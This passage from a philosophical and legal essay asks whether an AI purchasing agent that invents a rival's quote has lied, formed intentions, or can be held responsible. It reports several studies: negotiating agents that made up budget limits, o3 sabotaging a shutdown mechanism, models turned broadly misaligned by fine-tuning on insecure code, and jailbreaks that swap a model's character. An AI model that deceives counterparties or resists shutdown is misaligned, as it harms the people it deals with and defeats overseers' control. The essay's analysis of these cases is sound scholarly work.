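*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) takes the much more sceptical view that a chatbot's words have no literal meaning. One argument for this is that words mean something only if a speaker intends to communicate with them, and chatbots have no such intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) defends the same conclusion on similar grounds.

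Mallory thinks that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe, which can still teach them something about the real world, and that they are not deluded. For example, a person who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Joseph Weizenbaum, who invented ELIZA, was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program. On Mallory's account, she need not have believed that it was a person. The theory covers only the chatbots that existed in 2023, and Mallory allows that later systems might have intentions.

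If Mallory is right, the purchasing agent never intended to deceive anyone and, strictly speaking, made no statement. This conclusion would favor the wholesaler, because fraud requires a false statement. But a shopkeeper's scale that reads too heavy also makes no statement, and it still misleads customers. The supplier read the message as the wholesaler's own words, not as part of a game of make-believe, and may not even have known that software wrote it. A fictionalist should therefore say that if anyone made a false statement, the wholesaler did, through its software.

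*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character or, in a more complicated version of the view, many possible characters at once. This lets people use ordinary psychological words about the character without applying them to the model. If a chatbot played a negotiator, "the negotiator lied" would be true in the way that "Iago lied" is true of the character in *Othello*.

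An actor who plays Iago deceives nobody in the audience, but if he used the same skills to trick a stranger out of money, being in character would be no defence. He would have his own reasons for playing the part, and the role-play view leaves open whether a language model has anything comparable. Shanahan (2024) also argues, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, that the word "belief" belongs to explaining creatures that change their behaviour when they find things out, so it becomes less misleading as systems gain the ability to process images, retrieve web pages or run code. A purchasing agent that reads quotes and places orders is closer to such a creature than a chatbot that only answers questions.

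### A formal definition of intention

Even if the purchasing agent has beliefs and goals, or at least quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, it could have produced the false statement as a means to a lower price, as a side effect of something else, or by mistake. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a definition that helps distinguish these cases. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

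They describe an agent's state of mind by K, Pr and U. K is the set of situations that the agent thinks possible. Each situation is a pair (M, u), where M is a causal model, meaning a set of variables with equations for how they depend on one another, and u gives the background circumstances. Pr is the probability that the agent gives to each situation. U is a number for how much the agent likes each way that things could turn out. The agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing a if there is a set O′, which includes everything in O, such that

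$$\sum_{(M,u)\in K}\Pr(M,u)\,U(w_{M,\,A\leftarrow a,\,u})\;\le\;\max_{a'\in REF(a)}\;\sum_{(M,u)\in K}\Pr(M,u)\,U(w_{M,\,A\leftarrow a',\,O'\leftarrow o'_{a},\,u})$$

and no smaller set contained in O′ also satisfies the inequality.

Here A is the variable for the agent's action, and REF(a) is the set of alternative actions to compare with a. The symbol w stands for the outcome in the situation (M, u) after the changes listed beneath it. The values o′ₐ are those the variables in O′ would have had in that situation if the agent had done a. The left side is how well the agent expects to do by acting as it did, and the right side is how well it could expect to do by acting differently if the variables in O′ still came out as they would have under a.

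To intend a particular result, such as a price of eight dollars, the agent must intend to affect the price, think that its action might lead to that result, and expect to do at least as well with that result as with any other it thinks the action might produce.

Suppose the wholesaler wants 1,000 cases and the supplier charges ten dollars a case. The agent can send an honest request for a discount, which it expects the supplier to refuse, or it can invent a rival quote of eight dollars. It puts the chance that the supplier will believe and match this quote at 90 per cent. U is the money saved, so the false message has an expected value of 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800 dollars. The table gives the value of the honest request if different variables took the values they would have had after the false message.

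| What comes out as it would after the false message | Expected saving from the honest request | Does the agent intend to affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 dollars | |
| What the supplier believes about the rival's price | 1,800 dollars | Yes, as a means |
| The price that the supplier charges | 1,800 dollars | Yes, as its goal |
| Whether the supplier makes a loss | 0 dollars | No |

If the supplier were going to believe in the cheaper rival anyway, the agent could send the honest request and save just as much, so it intends to affect that belief. It does not intend the supplier's loss, because the loss does nothing for the wholesaler. One could add the loss to a set that includes the price, but the smaller set would work just as well. The loss is a side effect, which the agent foresees only if it has some idea of the supplier's costs. Tort law is stricter, because substantial certainty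 can be enough for intent, as in Garratt v. Dailey.

Now suppose the agent has misread an old email and is sure that the rival offered eight dollars. Its calculation is the same, so it still intends the supplier to believe in the offer. But it thinks the offer is real, so it has made an honest mistake. The difference is in Pr, the probability the agent assigns to the rival having made the offer. If Pr is close to zero, the agent is lying, and if it is somewhere in the middle, the agent looks reckless. The definition thus separates the two mental elements of fraud, since one can intend someone to rely on a statement without knowing that it is false.

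However, this definition of intention still applies to thermostats, because it covers anything that can be described as having probabilities and preferences. To use the formula for a language model, somebody has to find out from the model's behaviour or internal activity which probabilities and preferences to put into it.

### The Gervais and Nay experiments

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as evidence of intent. In the first, they told an agent to build a web server that required users to log in, but obstructed it with missing software, a lack of permission to use certain files, a network port already in use, or settings that became corrupted partway through. They randomised the order and severity of these problems across fifty trials. They measured how many different approaches the agent tried, how often it succeeded, how long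 it kept going before giving up, how often it referred to its earlier failures, and how often it switched to a different goal.

The agent never switched goals in the fifty trials. When it gave up, it reported the obstacle and did not substitute an easier task. It rarely repeated a failed command unchanged. Surprisingly, it finished the job most often when all four kinds of failure were active at once. Gervais and Nay think this is because small fixes were hopeless, so the agent abandoned its tools and started again another way, sometimes in a different programming language.

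In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions. One had instructions to minimise cost, keep its terms flexible and obtain the source code. The other had instructions to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a script. Every session ended in agreement, typically in less than half the permitted number of exchanges. The agents came up with contract terms that were not in their instructions. They also misled each other, for example by making up budget limits and cost constraints.

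Gervais and Nay say that these experiments show only that the agents behave in ways courts treat as signs of intent, not that they have minds. Even for that claim, the first experiment is limited evidence. The agent never changed its goal in fifty trials, but the true rate of change could still be nearly 6 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. More importantly, the agent had one clear task and apparently nothing else to pursue. A chess program also keeps trying to win after its opponent blocks its first plan.

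For an interpretivist, pursuing a goal competently in the light of information is most of what intending is, so calling this competent optimisation doesn't rule out intention. Someone like List, who thinks that agents need internal states of the right kind, would want to know what was going on inside the system. On either view, persistence in the purchasing case would show only that the system was trying to cut costs, which everyone accepts because the wholesaler told it to. The supplier has to show that the system knew the quote was false and meant the supplier to rely on it.

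The negotiation experiment is more relevant to that, although Gervais and Nay do not say how often the agents misled each other. An agent that claims a budget limit it does not have has said something false, and the claim is useful only if the other side believes it. But the agent may not have represented the claim as false. A model playing a tough buyer might mention a budget because tough buyers usually do. Andon Labs's rule for telling lies from mistakes requires better evidence, such as the true figure being in the text available to the model.

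### Measuring intention in current models

Chiappetta and Mahari propose a general test of how far a system behaves like something with intentions. Evaluators would score the system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without a prompt), commitment over time, and coherence. The average score places the system at one of five levels. As an illustration, they give an imagined assistant that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer about 3.0, which is in the second-highest level. They have not yet applied the test to real systems, and they warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation.

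A single score may be useful for their aim of deciding how much supervision a system needs, but it would be a poor guide to fault. A system that scored 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else would average 3.2 and reach the same level as the contract assistant, even though it foresaw none of the consequences of its actions. A high score would also not show whether a particular statement was a lie.

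Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition suggests a more direct experiment. An experimenter could run the purchasing agent through the same negotiation many times, telling it in some runs that the supplier has already agreed to eight dollars. If the agent invents rival quotes only when the price is still open, the quotes are probably a means to a lower price. If it invents them just as often either way, they are more likely a habit of its writing. The test needs no access to the model's internal workings, so in principle the supplier's expert witness could run it on the wholesaler's system.

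The results could be hard to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. If the agent's behaviour changes when a researcher tells it that the price is settled, its beliefs may have changed, or it may only be playing along. Running the test in the software the wholesaler uses, with realistic emails, would reduce this problem but might not remove it.

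Researchers could also look inside the model. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants them to explain AI systems by using both mechanisms and behaviour to work out what the systems believe, desire and consider probable. A probe that showed whether a model represented its own statement as false would be very useful to the supplier. Some researchers have argued that language models distinguish internally between true and false sentences, but Goldstein and Levinstein note that others, including Levinstein, have found flaws in the studies behind this claim. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers must analyse a system's behaviour before they can identify an internal state as a belief, a desire or an intention.

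For now, the best evidence about the purchasing agent would come from its records and from repeated trials. The supplier could check whether the rival's real price was in the text the agent was working from, whether the agent gave the wholesaler the correct figure, and whether it stops inventing quotes when they cannot affect the price. If all three are true, there is a good case that the agent had quasi-knowledge that its statement was false and a quasi-intention that the supplier rely on it. Someone who thinks knowledge requires consciousness could accept all of this and still deny that the agent knew anything.

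## What the unified agent would be in an AI system

The best evidence that the purchasing agent lied would be a mismatch between what it told the supplier and what it wrote elsewhere, but this assumes that one agent wrote both. The wholesaler's system might open a separate conversation with the language model for each task. In one conversation, the model reads the rival's price list and enters ten dollars in the wholesaler's records. In another, it tells the supplier that the rival charges eight. If a single agent did both, it appears to have lied. But if each conversation was a separate agent, the one that wrote to the supplier may never have seen the real price, and the one that saw the price told no lie.

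In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use the term "individuation problem" for the question of which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. They point out that even someone who treats talk of AI minds as a useful fiction has to answer it.

It is rarely hard to identify the unified agent in a company. The wholesaler's board sets goals that its departments share. When the warehouse's stock records don't match the accounts, someone has the job of finding out which is right. Orders can be traced to people with authority to place them, and the company still exists when a supplier complains two years later. Real firms do all this imperfectly, but it suggests four questions to ask about an AI system. Does the supposed agent keep one set of goals, correct its own inconsistencies, direct its acts from one point, and last long enough to answer for them? List's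 three conditions don't require all of this, since something could meet them for only ten seconds.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI system's act to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which identifies the AI agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't restrain Betty. If both twins are content as long as one of them gets her way, anyone who wants to restrain them has to treat them as a single agent. The number of agents therefore depends on who shares whose goals, not on the number of bodies.

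### Models, instances and threads

Chalmers rejects the obvious candidate, the trained model, and Beckmann and Butlin set out his three reasons. A model is an abstract mathematical function. It doesn't change during a conversation, although whatever the supplier is talking to seems to learn things. And it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. For example, while the purchasing agent presses the supplier for a discount, the same model may be negotiating for the supplier's other customers, or even for the supplier.

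However, some evidence suggests that copies of a model may have something like a shared goal. Arbel and colleagues describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown resisted more when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The inference is weak, because telling a model that it has no other copy may prompt a more dramatic story. Even if two copies both acted to preserve themselves, they could still pursue opposite goals in other matters, such as the price of soft drinks.

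Hardware is a worse candidate for the unified agent because providers often process successive replies in one conversation on different servers, and a single processor handles many conversations at once. Chalmers therefore considers the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of which machines run it. This is the most useful sense of "a running instance". But a provider may also switch models mid-conversation, for example from a fast one to one that reasons at length.

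Chalmers has five requirements for whatever we talk to when we talk to a language model. It must process our messages and produce the replies, persist through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, have the quasi-beliefs it appears to have, and be a single system. To meet the persistence requirement, he identifies it with the thread, a series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation so far from the one before. If the supplier asks at noon about a delivery date it agreed at nine, it can get a sensible answer whichever model replies.

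Beckmann and Butlin object that too little survives a change of model. A language model stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and uses them to predict later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. Some of what these links carry looks like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line and steered the line towards that word.

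Another machine running the same model can recompute almost the same results from the transcript. A different model can't use those results, so it computes its own, which might well lead to "habit" instead of "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation with two models contains two minds, one after the other.

Suppose the old model invents the rival's offer, and a new model takes over before the supplier asks whether the offer is firm. The new model finds the claim in what looks like its own earlier message, accepts it, and answers yes. On Chalmers's view, one agent lied and then forgot that it was lying. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, one agent lied and a different, honest agent replaced it. Beckmann and Butlin's description seems better for intentions, because the new model received nothing of the old model's plans except what the old model had written. But the thread is a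 better candidate for commitments, because a promise to pay within thirty days stays in the transcript, where the next model can read it and keep it.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all these candidates. He thinks little more than a transcript links one step of a conversation to the next, and a lasting conversational partner is an illusion. The stored results are a good objection to his view as long as the model stays the same. Besides, a lie needs only one message, so it doesn't require a lasting partner. His scepticism is more troubling if the agent must answer for the lie later. Someone can reopen a thread from its transcript, but the wholesaler holds the transcript and may have good reason to delete it.

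### Characters as real patterns

Keeling and Street (2026) disagree with Birch about where to find the character that a model plays. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, they argue that the character emerges in the conversation, as user and model each predict what the other will do, rather than existing inside the model. They rely on Dennett's idea of a real pattern. A pattern is real if describing it is more economical than listing every underlying physical detail, and a character has beliefs if attributing them gives the most efficient, accurate and robust predictions.

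This need not give minds to the characters in a game, a case Keeling and Street consider themselves. In their example, Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons as the Ruthless Queen and Cadenza the Bard. Callum can predict Roberta's moves by asking what the Queen wants, but he can do just as well by asking what Roberta wants, including her wish to keep the game going. The players' own wants also explain the moments when somebody stops to argue about the rules, so treating the two characters as additional minds explains nothing more.

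They argue that with a chatbot, nothing plays Roberta's part, because the underlying model has no coherent psychology of its own. But the user isn't just imagining the character, as the castaway in the film *Cast Away* does with his volleyball, Wilson. Two suppliers who tried to predict the purchasing agent could correct their guesses against its replies, while two castaways who tried to predict Wilson's opinions would have nothing to correct theirs against.

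Since the character belongs to the conversation, it can survive a change of model if the new model can play it. Keeling and Street's example is the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill in turn. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) similarly suggests that a character's continuity may matter independently of the continuity of whatever bears it.

The trouble is that characters can change very suddenly. Keeling and Street allow that a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round a model's training, may replace one character with another. But as Beckmann and Butlin point out, the new character would have access to everything the old one learned and intended. Suppose a courteous negotiator reads the rival's price list and then, after the supplier's third refusal, is replaced by a ruthless one that invents an offer. It seems more natural to say that one agent lost its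 scruples than that another agent replaced it. People likewise regard the railway worker Phineas Gage as the same man, although an iron rod through his brain changed his personality. Keeling and Street's own reasoning about the game also supports this view. If assuming one agent whose temper changes lets us predict the conversation as well as assuming two successive characters, we don't need the second character.

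An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin also makes the pirate example less reassuring. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and altered some of the model's stored results while leaving the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten, while the altered model called itself a "language model" every time. The result is preliminary and comes from a single model, but it suggests that a transcript alone doesn't determine which character continues the conversation.

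A character that recurs across conversations may be one mind. Beckmann and Butlin take this possibility seriously because models fall into recurring characters. Researchers who trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code found that it gave broadly misaligned answers, including violent recommendations, to half their test questions. Versions they trained on secure code gave no such answers. But if a recurring character is a single agent, the one that lied to the supplier could be working for thousands of other businesses at the same time, with no common goal about prices.

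It is also doubtful that an instruction to be a tough negotiator creates a character with a mind. Keeling and Street concede that when a user tells a model "You are a pirate", the instruction may explain the output just as well as attributing a psychology to the character would.

### A model with tools and memory

The purchasing agent also includes ordinary software. A program called a wrapper passes text to the model, reads the reply, and uses tools such as email to act on it. It may also keep notes for later conversations.

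*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) divides up the work using promise theory. The theory's basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about itself. The model returns text, and the wrapper doesn't have to act on it, so Burgess makes the wrapper responsible for acting on the model's reply and the owner ultimately responsible for the whole arrangement. This helps identify where somebody could have stopped the false message, but it is less convincing about who decided to send it. A wrapper that forwards every email the model drafts doesn't assess the claim about the rival's price, so it doesn't really choose to send a lie.

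The model, wrapper and notes together last longer than a thread. If conversations share notes, the rival's ten-dollar price recorded in one is available when the agent writes to the supplier in another. But the model may not use it. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proves that an agent can state its role, goals and constraints at different times even if they are never all active at once. The purchasing agent might answer correctly when asked what the rival charges and, later, whether it may mislead suppliers, yet write the message while neither fact is active. Someone relying on a recall test would then attribute to the agent knowledge and scruples that had no effect on the message.

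Over a few years, the developer may update the model, the staff may rewrite its instructions, and the notes will grow. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one at a time until none of the originals is left. Companies also survive this kind of change. But nobody can duplicate a company overnight with all its employees and their memories, whereas the wholesaler can easily duplicate its purchasing agent. Both copies would then have notes of having sent the false message, and neither would have a better claim to be the sender.

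### Companies as AI on social hardware

List suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, running on social hardware instead of electronic hardware. He borrows Rohit Parikh's term "social software", which covers procedures such as voting systems that people carry out somewhat as a computer carries out a program. His suggestion rests on functionalism, the view in philosophy of mind that a state is a belief because of the job it does, so a brain, a computer or an organisation could have one. Companies and AI systems both take in information from several sources, combine it, and have to keep the result consistent and up to date. If List is right, it makes sense to ask the same questions about both.

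Some people would reject the comparison altogether. Velasquez's objection that a company has no mind of its own would count equally against an AI system without consciousness. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) discusses a biological account on which an agent must draw the boundary between itself and its surroundings, without relying on an observer to do so. Barandiaran and Almendros apply this account to language models and conclude that the models are not agents. The worry is fair for models, instances and threads, because engineers and philosophers drew those boundaries. A company has some control over its own boundary, because it decides whom to hire and what software to buy.

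List concedes an important difference between companies and AI systems. A group agent such as a company is made up of people, because its acts consist of what its members do under its rules. Designers and operators typically only cause an AI system to exist and behave as it does. He compares them to parents, who greatly influence how their child turns out but are not parts of the adult.

This is also why he thinks the case for separate AI agency doesn't need anything like the impossibility theorem. List and Pettit needed the theorem because a company's attitudes supervene on what its members contribute, whereas an AI system's attitudes don't supervene on those of any human beings. If the staff of two wholesalers had identical beliefs and gave identical instructions to the same model, one system might still invent a quote while the other didn't, because models usually generate text partly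 at random.

This means an AI system depends less on people to act than a company does, but its goals are easier for people to change. A company acts through people, any of whom might refuse, as a clerk might refuse to send a letter she knows to be false. The purchasing agent can send its message without anyone at the wholesaler touching it. However, the wholesaler can wipe the agent's notes, switch it off, or change its goal by editing a sentence. A company's members can change its goals too, but they have to follow its procedures and persuade enough of their colleagues.

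The difference also depends on which candidate is the agent. If Keeling and Street are right, a character exists only in a conversation that both sides keep up, so the person at the other end is more like a constituent of the character than an outside cause. In the purchasing case, that person works for the supplier. It would be odd if the supplier, through its employee, helped make up the agent that cheated it, which is some reason to doubt that the character is the agent we are looking for.

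### Teams of models and mixed groups

A team of models is closer to a company, because it consists of its members. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder in 2030 who lets Claude fix a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some cheap open-source ones. Three months later, the FBI tells the householder that the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source models no longer exist, and nobody can establish which system approved the connection, or even how many agents there were.

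If one model assigns the tasks and overrules the other models, the team may be a single agent with helpers, like a firm whose owner makes every decision. A team that decides jointly is more like List and Pettit's groups. It also has the same problem, because their theorem applies to judgments no matter who makes them.

Suppose three models check the purchasing agent's messages before they go out, and one message contains the statement that the rival has offered eight dollars. All three models apply the rule that the statement is true if, and only if, the rival's price list gives eight dollars and the list is still in force. Model A marks both conditions as met, so it marks the statement true. Model B marks the price as eight but the list as expired, and Model C marks the list as in force but the price as ten, so both mark the statement false. By majority vote, the list gives eight dollars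 and is still in force, but the statement is false.

On List's conditions, the team's belief is whichever one guides its behaviour, so whether the team knew that the statement was false depends on the procedure it normally follows. Suppose the software follows the premise-based procedure and sends the message, although two of the three models rejected the statement. The supplier's lawyer would point to their votes, and the wholesaler's lawyer to the majorities on the premises. By List's test, the team made an honest mistake, even though most of its members thought the statement false. If the team normally went by the vote on the statement itself, the same three opinions would amount to a belief that it was false, and sending the message anyway would look like a lie.

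In practice, people and software usually work together. The purchasing agent might draft messages and record prices, while a manager approves large orders and the accounts department budgets from the recorded prices. List expects the boundaries between biological, electronic and social hardware to blur increasingly. In a mixed group, the software is part of the larger agent, much as a clerk is. It therefore stands in both of List's relations, because its developer caused it and the wholesaler partly consists of it.

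This ties the software's states more closely to the wholesaler than to the developer, but it doesn't make all of them the wholesaler's beliefs. The ten-dollar figure in the records is a good candidate because the accounts department relies on it, unlike a figure that came up in one conversation and affected nothing else.

Arbel and colleagues propose creating a unified agent rather than searching for one. Their "A-corp" is a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property and make contracts, and an act would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The AI managers would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money, so Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to have coherent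 aims.

That is a prediction, and human companies full of internal feuds can last for decades. The managers would also have to infer other systems' goals largely from their behaviour, which Arbel and colleagues admit can be misleading. The certificate would be useful even if the goals never became coherent, because it would show which company an act belonged to.

The table applies the four questions to an ordinary company and to each candidate.

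| | Keeps one set of goals? | Corrects its inconsistencies? | Directs its acts from one point? | Lasts long enough to answer for them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Mostly | Yes, through audits and votes | Yes, through its decision rules | Yes |
| Trained model | No | No, it doesn't change in use | No | Yes, if someone keeps a copy |
| Running instance | Usually | Within one conversation | Yes | Rarely |
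| Thread | Usually, but a new model may disturb them | Within one conversation | Yes, though the model may change | Only if someone keeps the transcript |
| Character | Yes, while it lasts | Sometimes | Only through the model | No, another may replace it |
| Model with tools and memory | While its instructions stay the same | Partly, since old notes may conflict | Usually | Yes, unless its owner wipes it |
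| Team of models | Only if the members' goals fit together | Only with a suitable rule | Only with a manager or a shared procedure | Often not |
| Deploying company with its software | Mostly | Yes, if staff check the software | Partly | Yes |

### Who made the false statement

The trained model is easy to rule out because it has no view about one wholesaler's rival. The running instance composed the sentence, and if the real price was in the text it was working from, it is also the best candidate for having quasi-known that the sentence was false. Treating the thread as the agent makes a difference only if the model changed partway through, and the character is probably only a way of describing how the instance behaved. The wrapper sent the message. But the supplier was dealing with the wholesaler, and the message gave the wholesaler's reason for wanting a lower price. In that sense the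 wholesaler made the statement, as a company makes the statements in a letter its clerk drafts.

If the real price came up only in a different conversation, the instance that wrote to the supplier may not have known what the rival charged. In that case, only the system with its shared notes, or the wholesaler as a whole, had both the true price and the false message, and it may never have connected them. The instance is also unlikely to be running by the time the supplier sues. The wholesaler will still exist, but it may never have had anything more than the right price in its records.

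## When an agent can be held responsible

Blame is appropriate only for a moral agent, which can judge its choices right or wrong and act on those judgments. A fox that digs into a henhouse meets List's conditions for an intentional agent, because it has something like a belief that there are hens inside and a desire to eat one, and it acts on both. But it would be a mistake to call the fox wicked, because it cannot consider whether it ought to leave the hens alone. Similarly, even if the supplier could show that the running instance had the rival's real price and made up a lower one anyway, it would not follow that the instance was to blame.

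Foxes can't be blamed for the harm they do, so farmers build better fences. The problem is harder when an agent that can't be blamed does a job that people used to do, because a clerk who sent the same message as the agent would have been to blame for it.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can use them to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. If a man burns his house down with a candle that works normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because candles are not supposed to explode.

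Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, when radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, the technician is not at fault, and society bears the cost.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns from its own video images which terrain is hard to cross. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle based its decision partly on experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias thinks more ordinary machines raise the same difficulty. A lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower might leave an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, or a robot dog might learn that galloping saves its battery and run into a child. A machine that learns by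 trial and error has to make errors, so its maker cannot simply remove them as flaws. Matthias concludes that neither maker nor operator has enough control to be responsible. Society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Unlike these machines, the purchasing agent runs on a model that doesn't learn while in use. But its developer still can't predict which messages it will write, since they depend on the emails it reads, the notes it keeps and, usually, chance. If unpredictability is enough to remove responsibility, Matthias's argument applies to the agent too. List thinks it isn't enough, but accepts that gaps in responsibility can arise even when everyone involved was careful.

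List uses a definition adapted from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. There is a responsibility gap when:

1. a "merely minimal agent", which can act but does not count as able to bear responsibility, does something;
2. nobody else is fully responsible for it; and
3. a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

The first condition rules out floods and landslides because no agent causes them. Himmelreich acknowledges that the definition covers harm done by animals, so the fox's raid may be a responsibility gap, though not a very worrying one. If the purchasing agent is a merely minimal agent, its false message meets the first and third conditions. Whether it meets the second depends on what people at the wholesaler and the developer did.

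### The ferry company

Philosophers had found similar gaps in companies. On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people, according to the British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*. An official inquiry severely criticised the company that ran the ferry, and List quotes a description of the company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness".

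An inquest jury found unlawful killing in 187 cases, according to the Law Commission's *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), and prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. In October 1990 the judge told the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals, including the ship's captain, for lack of evidence. The prosecution then dropped its case against the other two, the chief officer and an assistant bosun, as the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reported.

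Pettit uses the case to show that blaming only an organisation's members can leave some of the blame unassigned. The inquiry found that no single person at the company was responsible for safety, so each employee could say, with some truth, that the general sloppiness was not their doing. Even added together, the individual faults seem too small for so many deaths, a shortfall Pettit calls a deficit in the accounting books. He proposes blaming the company as well as its members. The procedures that made the disaster likely were the company's own, and it had assets and operating permits that a court or regulator could take away.

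List says the gap arose because the law did not treat the company as a responsible agent, which is only partly right. The company was a defendant, and English law already accepted that a company could commit manslaughter. The prosecution failed because the law required a guilty individual senior enough to stand for the company, and there was not enough evidence against anyone. So letting a court try a group agent isn't enough if the court can find the group at fault only by finding a person at fault. The collapse of the trial contributed to Britain's 2007 corporate manslaughter law, according to *Two Other Stories*.

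### Moral agency, knowledge and control

It is tempting to fill the gap in the purchasing case in the same way, by blaming the software. But as List points out, a hurricane isn't responsible for destroying a town just because hardly anyone else is. The company could fill the gap in the ferry case only if it was the right kind of thing to blame. List gives three conditions for this:

- **Moral agency.** It can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgments.
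- **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to make such judgments, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control.** It has the control needed to choose between its options.

For the first condition, List relies on Pettit's idea of a "conversable" agent, one that people can reason with. A farmer can keep a fox out or scare it off, but he can't persuade the fox that it has wronged him, and the fox can't justify what it did.

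The wholesaler is conversable if it is reasonably well run. When a supplier complains that the wholesaler's buyers invent quotes, the wholesaler can pass the complaint to a compliance department, decide that the practice is wrong and order the buyers to stop. According to List, a company responds to reasons if its conduct changes in response to them, however its organisation brings this about. This is his answer to the objection that only the human beings in the compliance department are responding to reasons.

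The ferry company is a harder case because a company so disorganised that nobody in it deals with safety may be unable to respond to arguments about safety. The worst-run companies would then be the least fit to blame. But the first condition requires only a capacity, and the ferry company's directors could have put somebody in charge of safety at any time. List and Pettit also give a practical "developmental rationale" for blaming such companies. A company that expects to answer for its sloppiness has a motive to set up the procedures that make it fit to be held responsible. Parents similarly treat children as responsible slightly before the children fully are.

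The second condition is easier for the wholesaler to meet. List requires only reasonable access to the truth, and the wholesaler had the rival's real price in its records and could have read its software's messages. Fraud requires actual knowledge, but the wholesaler could be to blame for poor supervision without knowing that it was deceiving anyone. It also had control, since it could have had staff approve every claim about a competitor's prices.

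The purchasing agent meets the knowledge condition if the real price was in the text it was working from, or if it could easily have looked the price up. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) gives a more detailed test for control. The system must have alternative courses of action, and its beliefs and goals must make the difference to which one it takes. Its algorithm need not be random or unpredictable, as long as there are good explanatory reasons to describe the system as choosing. List contrasts a premeditated crime with harm done by a sleepwalker, whose movements don't express a choice. The purchasing agent could have sent an honest request for a discount. If it also stops inventing quotes once the price is settled, its goal seems to make the difference, and it passes the test.

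The purchasing agent is most likely to fail on moral agency. In 2021 List saw a large gap between goal-directed behaviour and moral agency in AI systems, and described two ways to close it. Engineers could program moral rules into a system, which makes it easier to check but requires them to codify morality. Or they could train it on examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgment better but makes its reliability harder to verify in advance. The conduct of modern language models comes mostly from training, and they can discuss honesty with some subtlety. The purchasing agent would probably give a good answer if someone asked why inventing a quote is wrong.

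List's condition also requires the system to act on its moral judgments. A system that condemns invented quotes in one message and writes one in the next does not clearly do this. A human clerk who knows that lying is wrong and lies anyway is still to blame, but there is plenty of other evidence that moral judgments affect what the clerk does. The software's condemnation and its lie might be two unconnected pieces of text. One could test this by telling the agent, during many different negotiations, how an invented quote would harm the supplier. If it reliably stopped inventing quotes, and could tell this reason apart from a bad one, the case for treating it as a moral agent would be much stronger.

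### The people involved and List's licensing proposal

List thinks people are responsible for what a group or an AI system does only if they played certain roles. In the purchasing case, the roles might look like this:

| Role | What it covers | In the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | Operating the system knowingly, willingly and without coercion | The employee who set it to work on the soft-drinks order |
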